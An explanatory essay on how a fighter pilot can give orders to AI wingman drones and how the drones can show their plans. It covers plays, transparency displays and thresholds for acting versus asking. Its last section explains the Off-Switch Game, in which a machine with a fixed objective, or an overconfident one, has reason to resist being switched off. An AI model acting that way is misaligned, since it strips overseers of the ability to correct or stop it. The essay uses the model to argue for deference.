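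*Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) argues that people who don't know each other's aims have to make educated guesses about them, while an order makes the aims clearer to both sides. An order also gives the supervisor something to compare the subordinate's behaviour with. If a wingman goes north because it inferred that the pilot wanted cover there, the pilot may not know whether it misjudged the pilot's intent, reacted to a threat or broke down. If the pilot had ordered it to cover the south, the error would be obvious.

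### What a play contains

Miller's solution is the *play*, a named plan agreed in advance. The pilot calls the play and can adjust it, and the machine fills in the details. The idea comes from American football, where the quarterback calls a few code words and every player knows what to do. The Air Force made the same comparison when an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in October 2026.

*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) adapted the idea for uncrewed combat aircraft. At the time, drones over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five human controllers each, and the DARPA programme behind the work aimed to have one person control at least five aircraft.

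A play has a name, a goal and a tree of smaller tasks that can achieve it. Some tasks are required, and others are optional or have several acceptable methods. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a ground attack always includes flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It can also include suppressing the enemy's defences, which the aircraft can do with artillery support, a decoy or an additional attack. The pilot has to specify the target, but the software can choose the route unless the pilot wants to.

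The pilot and the software share this tree, so the pilot can give an order at any level. "Ground attack" leaves almost everything to the software, while "ground attack, with a decoy, along this valley" leaves much less. Miller and Parasuraman's *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007) treats this shared model of tasks as a requirement for delegation.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each giving the subordinate a different duty. The examples here are for an AI wingman.

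| The pilot states | The wingman's duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means | Find out who is on that ship |
| A plan | Follow it, whatever the outcome | Fly this search pattern |
| Something to avoid | Avoid it | Don't fly over the island |
| Something to include | Do it as part of the plan | Photograph the harbour on the way |
| A policy | Get the best result by the pilot's priorities | Staying hidden matters more than speed |

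If the wingman can't carry out any of the first four, it has to report that.

Whether the pilot states a goal or a plan can change what the wingman should do. If the ship leaves the search area, a wingman told to identify it should follow, but one told to fly the search pattern should stay and keep searching. A pilot who used the same words for both would sometimes get the wrong behavior.

### One play from call to execution

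Suppose a pilot orders a wingman to search an area, stay below 1,500 metres and report before closing in on anything it finds. In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte divide a task into an action, a target, success criteria and constraints. Here the action is to search and the target is the area, which the pilot might outline on a map. The altitude limit is a constraint. The software can work out from the action that success means covering the whole area. The pilot must also either name the aircraft or say when the search should happen and let the software choose the aircraft.

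The software then checks whether the order is possible. Say the area measures 40 by 20 kilometres, and from 3,000 metres the wingman's camera covers a strip four kilometres wide. The search would take five passes, or 200 kilometres of flying, which is 20 minutes at 600 kilometres per hour if we ignore the turns. From 1,500 metres the same camera covers a strip only two kilometres wide, so the search would take ten passes and 40 minutes.

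If the wingman has only enough fuel to search for 30 minutes, the order is impossible, though the pilot probably didn't notice. Miller's planning software would report the problem. Dudek and Schulte would also have the software suggest alternatives, which here could be a higher altitude limit or a smaller area.

Once the order is feasible, the planner produces a complete flight plan. Another program adjusts the plan from moment to moment and passes instructions to the software that flies the aircraft.

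Then the camera picks up a ship. The instruction "report before closing in" is ambiguous. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) separates three levels of authority, and the instruction could refer to any of them. At the "inform" level, the wingman tells the pilot and goes ahead, and the pilot can't veto it. At the "override" level, it goes ahead unless the pilot stops it. At the "approval" level, it waits for the pilot to agree. If the link failed just after the report was sent, the wingman would approach the ship at the first two levels and stay away at the third. The pilot and the software therefore need a shared definition of "report" before take-off.

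### Orders still leave something to infer

A play can't cover everything, however carefully people design it. Miller illustrates this with football's "Hail Mary", in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws the ball to one of them, which they can do in infinitely many ways. The captain also doesn't need to tell anyone not to shoot the opposing players, because everyone on the team knows the rules of football and of their society.

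Miller calls this shared background, which is the unspoken part of intent, a "backplane", and concedes that efficient orders have to rely on it. An order that covered everything would be a computer program, and its author would have to foresee every contingency.

*Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024) lists three ways people convey a task to a robot: explicit instructions, demonstrations and shared expectations. A machine that gets only the instructions can take them too far. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory.

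Even simple orders depend on context. In Miller's prototype, "airfield denial", an attack that stops an enemy from using an airfield, begins with a take-off. If a supervisor gives this order to a drone that is already circling, the software has to detect that it can skip the take-off. Miller described this as an unsolved problem for giving orders in real time, though it's easier than judging whether a fishing boat counts as something to report.

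Still, inferring how to carry out a known goal is much safer than inferring the goal itself. In the earlier thunderstorm example, a wingman concluded from its pilot's turn that the mission was over. A wingman with orders to search would have kept searching. It might have chosen a poor search pattern, but the pilot could have corrected that fairly easily.

Explicit orders have the opposite weakness, because they go out of date. If the pilot really was going home but forgot to say so, the wingman with orders would keep searching alone until it ran low on fuel. A wingman that relied on inference would follow the pilot home.

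### What explicit orders cost

Orders also take time. In Miller's prototype, a person could create an airfield denial plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections: the play, a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Miller's team designed this version for planning on the ground, where five selections is very few.

Five selections might be too many in a fighter. At two seconds each, they would keep the pilot busy with the screen for ten seconds, during which a fighter flying at 900 kilometres per hour would travel 2.5 kilometres. Separate orders for four wingmen would take 40 seconds and ten kilometres. The briefing could supply some of the details in advance, and the pilot could give one order to a whole group. Bundeswehr University Munich has studied the second approach, with a pilot assigning tasks to a small team of drones as a whole.

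Pilots are also least able to give orders when they most need help. The designers of the helicopter associate considered a crew under small-arms fire, which the helicopter's sensors might not detect. The software could infer the attack from the crew's evasive manoeuvres, communications and handling of weapons. Such a crew may have no time to call a play.

The fighter also has to transmit every order by radio, and an enemy may detect the transmission. A pilot who keeps radio silence can't call a new play, and after a link loss the wingman wouldn't receive one. The wingman can still finish its last play or switch to a fallback from the briefing. Miller mentions existing drones that return to a set point when they lose the control signal. But the Swedish experts disagreed about what should happen after a link loss, so a single built-in fallback would go against what some pilots want. The pilot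 should probably choose the fallback before each mission.

Long before the flight, someone has to write the plays, engineers have to make sure the aircraft can carry them out, and pilots have to learn them. In Miller's prototype, users couldn't yet add their own top-level plays, so a pilot who wanted something new would have had to build it from smaller tasks, which takes longer.

### Tasks instead of waypoints

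The main alternative to giving a drone tasks is to give it waypoints, or positions to fly to in turn. The Munich researchers compared the two in a simulated helicopter whose crew directed drones. Brüggenwirth, Strenzke and colleagues (2010) report that guiding the drones by waypoints, unlike by tasks, caused "severe problems".

This is not surprising, because waypoints leave a lot of work to the crew. In a scenario from Brüggenwirth and colleagues, a transport helicopter delivers troops while an attack helicopter protects it. There are unknown vehicles around the area, and the drones have to photograph each one before a crewed helicopter passes. Someone using waypoints would have to work out every drone's route and timing. If the drones accept tasks instead, the commander can order a photograph, and their software assigns the job, plans the flight, points the camera and takes the picture.

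The result is good evidence against steering drones by waypoints from a busy cockpit, but it is little help in estimating how much workload and how many mistakes a pilot would avoid by giving them tasks instead. The helicopter's commander also didn't have to fly, unlike the pilot of an F-22.

Giving tasks also wasn't enough to solve the problem. In another Munich experiment, one person steered an aircraft and gave tasks to an uncrewed team. Brüggenwirth and colleagues conclude that the person still needed an assistant system to avoid human-factors problems such as overload. Plays make each order shorter, but the pilot may still need help deciding what to order and when.

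The drone can also interpret a task correctly and perform it badly. Brüggenwirth and colleagues describe a drone that had to fly home and stay away from missile sites. Its software followed the shortest route. When the drone came too close to a site, the software steered it away and then returned to the shortest route. This usually produced a sensible curve around the danger, but because the software didn't look ahead, the drone could get stuck in a loop, which clearer orders wouldn't have prevented.

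### Touch, speech and typed language

A pilot can call a play by touchscreen, by voice or with a cursor. A touchscreen gives the pilot a fixed set of choices and leaves little doubt about which one they pressed. But the pilot has to look at the screen and free a hand, which is hard during a tight turn. Speech leaves the eyes and hands free, but the software has to recognise the words of a pilot who may be straining to breathe, over cockpit noise and radio calls.

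Dudek and Schulte built touch and voice interfaces for a fighter cockpit and studied how the interfaces affected mission performance and which one participants preferred. They considered the relative benefits an open research question and planned to combine touch and voice. Combining them seems sensible because some details are easier to point at than to say. For example, a pilot could say "search" and draw the area with a finger.

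Small error rates add up when an order has several parts. Suppose, as an invented example, that speech software gets the action, target, altitude limit and reporting rule each right 98% of the time, and that the errors are independent. It would get the whole order right only about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), so roughly one order in 13 would contain a mistake. Accuracy on single words or details can therefore make a voice interface look better than it is.

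Large language models let people give orders without learning a fixed vocabulary. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns an instruction in a chat box into a drone's flight path. The language model extracts the kinds of places to visit and the limits on the flight. A map service finds the actual places, and conventional algorithms choose the order of stops, avoid restricted airspace and produce a path that the drone can fly. The person can check and change the result at each stage.

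In tests on more than 2,000 pairs of US airports, the system had a mission success rate above 97% and turned an instruction into a plan in under three seconds. That is fast enough for many orders to a wingman, but not for a call to break away from a missile.

The 97% measures whether the system produced a successful flight plan, which it could do even if the language model misunderstood the person and chose the wrong airport. Yuan and colleagues evaluated the model's understanding separately. The missions were civilian, such as patrolling a forest, making deliveries and flying a drone from New York to Los Angeles with fuel stops. A fighter pilot giving spoken orders would also face speech recognition errors and have much less time to read the result in a chat box.

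However, the division of labour is worth copying. The language model only translates the instruction into a structured plan, so other software can check that plan against the map, the fuel and the rules before the aircraft moves. This check would not be possible if the language model controlled the aircraft directly.

### What read-back catches

Pilots and air traffic controllers already guard against misheard orders with *read-back*, in which the receiver repeats an instruction so that the sender can correct it. A wingman could do the same by voice or text. If the software transcribed "below 1,500" as "below 5,000", the pilot would have a good chance of noticing.

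Miller lists three questions a supervisor might ask when a subordinate does the wrong thing: whether the subordinate heard the order, whether both understood its terms the same way, and whether the subordinate could carry it out. Read-back mainly answers the first. A wingman could repeat "report before closing in" perfectly and still interpret it as permission to close in without waiting for an answer. It could also repeat an order it doesn't have the fuel to complete.

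It would therefore help more if the wingman stated its plan for carrying out the order. If it replied "Ten passes, 40 minutes, then wait for your approval", the pilot could notice a misunderstanding that would be hidden if it only repeated the pilot's words. Dudek and Schulte recommend that the drone describe its intended actions before it starts. The next section covers how it can display them.

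Confirmation does little to catch limits that the pilot forgot. If the pilot didn't mention a neighbouring country's border, a read-back of the order won't include it. The pilot may also confirm a mistaken order because it matches what they meant to say. Miller argues that catching a supervisor's mistakes isn't the subordinate's responsibility, though doing so would be helpful.

Frequent confirmation also uses up the time that plays are supposed to save, and pilots asked to confirm every order will probably start approving requests without reading them. The wingman should question only orders that conflict with something it knows. In Miller's example, a subordinate given a probably fatal order replies, "I can do that but I may not come back", and asks whether the supervisor is sure. Dudek and Schulte similarly propose that the software give feedback when a task conflicts with the mission's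 objectives or with other tasks.

### Stating the purpose and limits

Few pilots would want to state all of their intent or leave the aircraft to infer all of it. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) showed German Air Force pilots a mock-up of a cockpit display and asked how they would like to work with an AI system for managing missions. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) reports that the pilots wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible, but also wanted a quick way to give the system new instructions and limits, such as a no-fly zone.

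When the pilots changed a plan by hand, they preferred to adjust its general priorities, such as by changing the level of risk or putting completing the tasks ahead of keeping to the schedule, always within the commander's intent. These preferences come from a workshop, so they don't show that pilots would perform better this way. They fit the Swedish interviews, in which the experts wanted to understand the wingman but not control it.

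Software needs a way to act on such priorities. Planning algorithms usually weigh a fixed set of factors chosen by their designers. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues instead let the operator guide the algorithm's objectives. In Miller's version, each policy statement is a rule with a value, and the software adds up the values for each option.

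For example, identifying a ship might add 10 points, and entering an enemy radar's range might subtract 15. If the wingman could identify the ship only by entering that range, the total would be −5, so it would stay away. If the pilot raised the value of identification to 20, the total would be +5 and the wingman would go in. No pilot would want to type in such numbers during a fight, but Miller's policies come in bundles, so planners could prepare a cautious bundle and a bold one for the pilot to switch between. A pilot could also state only the top priority and let the software estimate the rest, as in one version of Schneider's estimator.

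Inference could also make explicit orders quicker to give. If software in the fighter inferred that the pilot was probably about to attack, it could put the three most likely plays at the top of the tablet with the target already filled in, so the pilot would need one tap instead of five. A wrong guess would only mean a moment of searching through a menu, because the wingman wouldn't act until the pilot had chosen. The same software could detect that the pilot had turned for home while a search play was still running, and offer to end it.

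The pilot should give a reason along with a limit where possible. One limit the German pilots suggested was to always keep 50% of the drones within a certain distance of the fighter. With four drones, two would stay close. If the enemy shot one down, half of the remaining three would be one and a half, so the software would have to decide whether to keep one or two nearby. Two is better if the pilot wants protection, and one may be better if the pilot mainly wants to search a large area. If the pilot had added "in case I'm attacked" to the limit, the software could have used that reason to choose two.

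## How does the wingman show the pilot what it will do?

After giving a wingman its orders, the pilot still needs to know how it will carry them out. Suppose the wingman is searching for ships to the north, and the pilot wants to cross the same airspace. A pilot who can't predict the wingman's next turn has to wait, go around, keep watching it or take control, as the Swedish experts said they might. So a hard-to-predict wingman could add to the pilot's workload even if it inferred the pilot's intent perfectly.

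Researchers use *transparency* to mean how well a machine lets people see what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. A pilot needs this from a wingman. Some engineers use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for automation that users never notice. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls the first sense "seeing-into" and the second "seeing-through".

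### Three levels of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out a model that many later experiments have used. It adapts Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and predict what will happen next. The model lists what a machine would have to display for a person to perceive, understand and predict what the machine does.

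The table applies its three levels to one change of route. The wingman is searching for ships when it detects an unknown radar ahead and goes around it.

| Level | What the pilot learns | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wingman's state, goals and planned actions | "Turning east, then resuming the search." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it is working within | "Unknown radar ahead, and you ranked staying hidden above speed." |
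| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Search ends six minutes late. Fuel is enough. Radar's position is uncertain by five kilometres." |

With only the first message, the pilot knows where the wingman is going but might mistake the turn for a malfunction. The second explains the turn and lets the pilot correct the wingman's reasoning. The pilot may know that the radar belongs to a friendly ship, or that the enemy has already found both aircraft and hiding is pointless. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a similar case, in which a planner works within three constraints and the operator knows from intelligence reports that one no longer matters. Without seeing the planner's reasons, the operator might never realise that a better plan was available. The third message lets the pilot decide whether a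 six-minute delay is acceptable.

Reading all three messages aloud at 150 words a minute would take about 12 seconds. If four wingmen changed course at once, the pilot would have to listen for about 50 seconds. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the planned action and the expected outcome. Here, reading those aloud would take less than six seconds if the remark about the radar's position were left out. Nobody had tested this suggestion when Bhaskara reviewed the research for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017).

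### Early experiments with uncrewed vehicles

The best-known test of the model is in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). College students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent, which the students had to consider themselves.

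Each student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The percentages below come from Bhaskara's review.

| What the students saw | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the reasons for it | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and the uncertainties | 89% | 81% |

Five of every eight recommendations were good and three were bad. Students made the right choice about 68% of the time when they saw only the plan and 86% of the time when they saw all the information. With the extra information, they took no longer to decide and reported no more workload. Seeing the uncertainties, such as not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, helped students a lot in rejecting bad advice but only a little in accepting good advice.

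This is encouraging for AI wingmen, because a plan that conflicts with the commander's intent is the kind of mistake a wingman would make if it misread its pilot. But the students accepted about a fifth of the bad plans even when they were shown all the information. In a replication with a slightly different screen, participants again performed best when the uncertainties were included, but they took longer to respond.

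More information can also do harm. In another experiment, participants guided a convoy while software recommended route changes. Those who saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. When the experimenters also displayed how old the fog report was, the benefit disappeared. The researchers thought the extra detail was ambiguous, because an hour-old report might mean that the fog had lifted or just that nobody had checked again.

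### Newer results

van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments from military, aviation, nuclear and other work. Overall, transparency tended to improve people's understanding and performance, usually without adding to their workload. One experiment even involved a simulated wingman, which countered surface-to-air missiles. Participants reported less workload when it communicated its intentions to support them and correct their errors. They only had to monitor it, though, and 12 of the 17 experiments used people who weren't experts in the work.

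Recent experiments from the University of Western Australia are less reassuring. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of them, in which people chose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of imperfect software. Greater transparency helped participants accept good advice, decide faster and feel less burdened. It didn't help them reject bad advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the software in general. This is a serious problem for a wingman's display, since one of the main reasons to show a pilot the plan is to let the pilot catch a bad one.

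The results may differ from Mercado's because the errors were of a different kind. The Australian software overlooked an environmental factor or miscalculated its effect, so participants had to check figures to find the mistake. A plan that ignores the commander's intent may be easier to spot. Mercado's software was also wrong more often, in three missions out of eight compared with one in five in the newest Australian experiments, which gave the students more reason to be suspicious.

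Tatasciore and colleagues found that students were no more accurate when they chose how much detail to see than when the experimenters chose for them. They tested 73 students and then another 88, who asked for the detailed display on 39% and 43% of missions, respectively. The first group asked for more detail when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. A button marked "why?" would take up little space on a pilot's tablet, but designers shouldn't count on pilots pressing it when the stakes are high.

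The design of a display can matter more than how much information it contains. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students one of three displays for a similar task. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with bar graphs of each vehicle's final scores, and 15.7 seconds with graphs that also used simple symbols to show how the software had calculated the scores. The extra information improved the students' choices only when the software also recommended a vehicle.

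Even 15.7 seconds is a long time in air combat. Trained pilots should be quicker than students doing a new task, but these experiments are a poor guide to what a pilot can absorb during a fight.

Saying what the uncertainty is about also helps. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency made people use the software's advice more accurately, but information about its confidence did not. Mercado's students saw the source of the doubt, such as the fog, which gave them something to think about. "Radar's position is uncertain by five kilometres" is therefore probably more useful to a pilot than "Plan confidence 71%". Chen and colleagues likewise recommend ranges and pictures over numerical probabilities, which people often misjudge.

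### What to show, when and through which channel

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers have concentrated on what a machine should communicate and neglected when and how. It classifies messages by level of transparency, by whether they concern an immediate action, a short-term plan or a long-term goal, and by whether people see, hear or feel them. Its transparency levels differ slightly from Chen's. It puts planned actions at level 3, while Chen puts them at level 1, so two "level 3" displays may show different information.

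The scheme's examples are civilian, such as a delivery drone that beeps as it descends and a factory robot that signals a worker through a vibrating device worn on the body, but it is still a sensible way to divide up a wingman's messages. If the wingman is about to turn across the pilot's path, the pilot needs a tone or a very short voice call immediately. A new search route can appear as a line on the map for the pilot to check when convenient. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype that draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms the plan. A longer explanation of the wingman's priorities can wait for a quiet moment.

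Each channel has a drawback. A line on a map shows a route best but draws the pilot's eyes down, and speech competes with the radio. A vibration can attract attention without either problem, but it can't convey much, and a pilot might not notice it during a hard turn. Sending a message through several channels makes it harder to miss, but four wingmen all doing this would soon become a nuisance.

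The data link limits the size of these messages less than it might seem. A route of ten points, each with a position, height and time, could fit in about 160 bytes. One second of video at a megabit per second takes 125,000 bytes, nearly 800 times as much. The bigger problem is that an enemy may detect even a short transmission.

The wingman could transmit less if the fighter ran a copy of the wingman's planner. Given the same orders and map, the copy could predict the wingman's route, and the wingman would need to report only when it departed from that route. This would work only if both computers had the same information. In the unknown radar example, the fighter's copy would keep predicting the old route until the wingman reported the detection.

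After a link loss, the display will also go out of date, and a pilot could easily mistake the wingman's last reported position for its current one. The fog experiment suggests that a time stamp alone may be a poor warning. The display could instead draw a growing area around the last position. After one minute at 900 kilometres per hour, the wingman could be up to 15 kilometres away. A fallback agreed before take-off would narrow the area.

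### Movement as a signal

A wingman can also show its plans by how it flies. In 2013, roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished *predictable* motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. A robot arm reaching for the right-hand of two cups moves predictably if it goes straight there. To be legible, it might first swing further to the right, so that an observer can quickly rule out the other cup.

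The calculation is goal recognition in reverse, because the machine chooses its movements to help an observer infer its goal. In a simple version, the observer's belief in each goal G after seeing part of a path is proportional to:

P(G) × exp(−β × detour)

As in goal recognition, P(G) is the prior and β sets how strongly a detour counts against a goal. The detour here is how much farther the aircraft would fly by following the observed path and then going straight to G than by going straight to G from the start. A legible path makes the probability of the true goal high as early as possible.

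Suppose two ships lie about 40 kilometres ahead of a wingman, five kilometres either side of its centre line, and it is going to inspect the one on the right. The ships are equally likely targets, and β is 1 per kilometre. After the wingman had flown ten kilometres straight towards the right-hand ship, an observer would put the probability that this ship is the target at 60%. If the wingman instead flew the first ten kilometres at 30 degrees to the right of the centre line, the probability would be 83%, but the trip would be about one kilometre longer.

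This would help little if the pilot saw the wingman only on a display. After those ten kilometres, the two paths would be less than four kilometres apart, which is under one centimetre on a 20-centimetre-wide screen covering 80 kilometres. The wingman would also take 40 seconds to fly that far, while a label could show the ship's name at once. Legible motion would be more useful after a link loss, when the pilot could follow the wingman by radar but receive no messages.

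An enemy with a radar could also infer the wingman's target from exaggerated motion. If the pilot already knows the target from the order, the exaggeration would inform only the enemy. It could also alarm a pilot watching for departures from the plan. Predictable motion is therefore usually better when the pilot knows the wingman's task.

The pilot and the wingman could also agree on signals before take-off. A full circle to the left, for example, could mean "I'm going home". An enemy who saw it wouldn't know what it meant, at least the first time. But the circle would take time and fuel, and the wingman couldn't be sure the pilot had seen it.

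### Showing what the wingman thinks the pilot wants

The wingman could show the pilot what it has inferred about the pilot's intent, as well as its own plans. Bhaskara describes a model by the researcher Joseph Lyons that includes a version of this idea, called "robot-of-human transparency". In Lyons' model, a robot communicates its understanding of a person's state, such as fatigue, and both share an understanding of who is responsible for which task.

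A US military research project built a simple form of this into the display of a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The display shows the robot's goal and resources, and what the robot perceives the soldiers to be doing. In an experiment, participants understood and predicted the robot best when the display also included its reasons and forecasts. The experiment didn't test whether people could correct the robot's view of them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes controls for human input as a planned addition. In the 1990s, the designers of the helicopter associate had already added buttons that let crews see and correct the task the software had inferred.

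Such a display could have prevented the mistake in the earlier example, in which the pilot turned to avoid a thunderstorm and the wingman inferred that the pilot was returning to base. The tablet could show "You are returning to base. Wingman will end the search and follow." The pilot would see the error and its consequence, and could tap "continue search". The display should also include a "none of these" button, because the pilot's goal might be missing from the software's list. If the pilot tapped it, the wingman could keep to its last order without knowing what the pilot was doing.

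The message shouldn't include the software's 71% probability for returning to base, which would make a wrong guess look well founded.

A display that showed every inference would flicker constantly. The Munich software, for example, split a single task into fragments as the pilot looked around the cockpit. It would be better to show a new inference only when it would change what the wingman does. If the pilot might be avoiding weather or inspecting a ship, and the wingman would continue searching either way, the display doesn't need to distinguish between them.

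The display needn't use the data link much either. If the inference software runs in the fighter, the pilot can correct the inferred intent before the fighter sends anything to the wingman.

Pilots won't catch every error this way. The Australian results suggest they may be too ready to agree with a well-explained guess. A pilot who doesn't correct the display may not have seen it, so the software shouldn't treat silence as agreement. A gaze tracker could detect whether the pilot had looked at the message, but not whether they had understood it.

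## When should the wingman act, ask or hold back?

Checking an inference with the pilot takes attention and time, and if the link is lost, the wingman can't check. So it needs a rule for when its inference about the pilot's intent is good enough to act on.

Suppose the pilot and the wingman are approaching enemy aircraft with their radars off. The pilot turns sharply, and the wingman's software infers that the pilot now wants it to switch its radar on and search. Doing so will help if the inference is right, but if the pilot still wants to surprise the enemy, the radar will reveal both aircraft.

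Let p be the probability that the software has read the pilot correctly. Say that acting rightly is worth 10, acting wrongly costs 100, and holding back is worth 0. Asking costs 2, for the pilot's attention and the extra transmission. It reveals the answer, so the wingman then acts if it was right and holds back if it was wrong. On average, the options are worth:

- Act: 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100
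- Ask: 10p − 2
- Hold back: 0

At p = 0.7, acting would lose 23 points on average and asking would gain 5. The wingman should hold back when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.98, and act only when it is above 0.98.

When the link fails, the wingman can no longer ask the pilot. It should then act rather than hold back if the probability that it has read the pilot's intent correctly is above 100/110, or about 0.91. This means it should act on a reading of 0.95, even though it would have checked the same reading with the pilot a minute earlier. If holding back carries a penalty of 20, because it leaves the pilot exposed to an enemy the radar would have found, the threshold falls to about 0.73. A wingman acting on readings that weak would be wrong about one time in four.

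| Situation | Hold back below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Busy pilot, so asking costs 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mistake easy to undo, so acting wrongly costs 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Link lost | 0.91 | – | 0.91 |
| Link lost and holding back costs 20 | 0.73 | – | 0.73 |

### Who chooses the values

All these values are invented, and no measurement could supply the right ones. Someone has to decide how bad losing surprise is compared with leaving a pilot exposed, and the wingman's behaviour depends heavily on the answer. Only the ratios between the values matter, since doubling them all leaves the thresholds unchanged. A commander could therefore start by judging how large the harm from a mistake would be relative to the benefit of a success. The answer will differ between missions and actions. For example,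 a wingman that wrongly moves a little closer to its pilot can move back, but it can't undo the harm if the enemy detects its radar.

The probability also has to be well calibrated, meaning that when the software reports 0.98, it is right 98% of the time. If it reports 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time in those cases, the wingman will act without asking and lose 1 point on average, whereas asking would have gained 7.

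Calibration this fine is hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, testers would need about 150 independent cases in a row without a mistake, all in situations like the one the wingman will face. Some of the recognition methods described earlier, such as the one in the Munich software, don't produce a usable p.

### What a question costs

The example assigns a small penalty to asking, but a pilot in a turning fight may find any question very disruptive. With these values, a question is never worth asking if its penalty is more than about 9 points.

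*Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025) reports four simulator studies with German Air Force fighter pilots. Part of the system pointed out possible problems with a pilot's order and suggested alternatives. This could help pilots notice the system's errors, but they took longer than when an assistant simply proposed a solution. Dudek concludes that designers should choose between the two methods case by case. The slower method is worth using when an unnoticed error would have serious consequences.

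Asking probably also burdens the pilot more as the number of wingmen grows. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) gave pilots more and more drones to control, asked them where the drones were and timed how quickly their gaze responded. Measurements like these could give a better-founded value for this burden than the invented figure of 2.

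A slow link also delays the answer. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) presents software for a drone on a possible collision course that can pass control between the onboard avoidance system and a remote pilot whose commands may arrive late. A wingman would similarly need to judge whether it has time to wait for an answer before asking. If it is closing on another aircraft at 1,800 kilometres per hour, the distance between them shrinks by 2.5 kilometres during a five-second wait.

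### Why a machine would defer to a person

The calculation above is a version of a problem from AI safety. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason not to, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

In the game, the robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but only the person knows whether a particular action is good. The robot can take the action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

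If the person always makes the right choice, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than its other options, because the person will allow a good action and press the switch to stop a bad one. This holds even if the robot is nearly certain the action is good.

If asking had no penalty, waiting for the pilot's answer would score an average of 100(1 − p) points more than acting under the wingman's payoff values, where p is the probability that its reading of the pilot's intent is right. That difference is the expected loss from acting on a wrong reading, and it is above zero unless p is exactly 1. The wingman acts without asking when p is above 0.98 only because asking carries a 2-point penalty.

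The off-switch game is a simple *assistance game* (formally, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's goals but only the person knows them. The machine treats everything the person does, including trying to stop it, as evidence about those goals. A wingman built this way would take a recall order as a sign that its plan was wrong, whereas one that scored points for every ship it identified would have a reason to finish the search before returning.

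### When the argument for deferring fails

The result depends on the machine being unsure and the person being reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the trade-off for a robot whose belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is how much better waiting is than the best alternative, so waiting is the best choice only if Δ is positive. μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about the action's value. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess.

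An overconfident robot has a σ² close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes and any chance that the person is mistaken becomes a reason not to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the person first signals a preference and the robot learns from it. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Too much doubt is also a problem, because a wingman that doubted everything would ask constantly and be little help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that exaggerated doubt did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

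The case for waiting is also weaker when the person is prone to mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Pilots are far better judges, but they may be straining against a hard turn or focused on one enemy. In the researchers' model, people err mostly when little is at stake, but in combat the opposite may be true.

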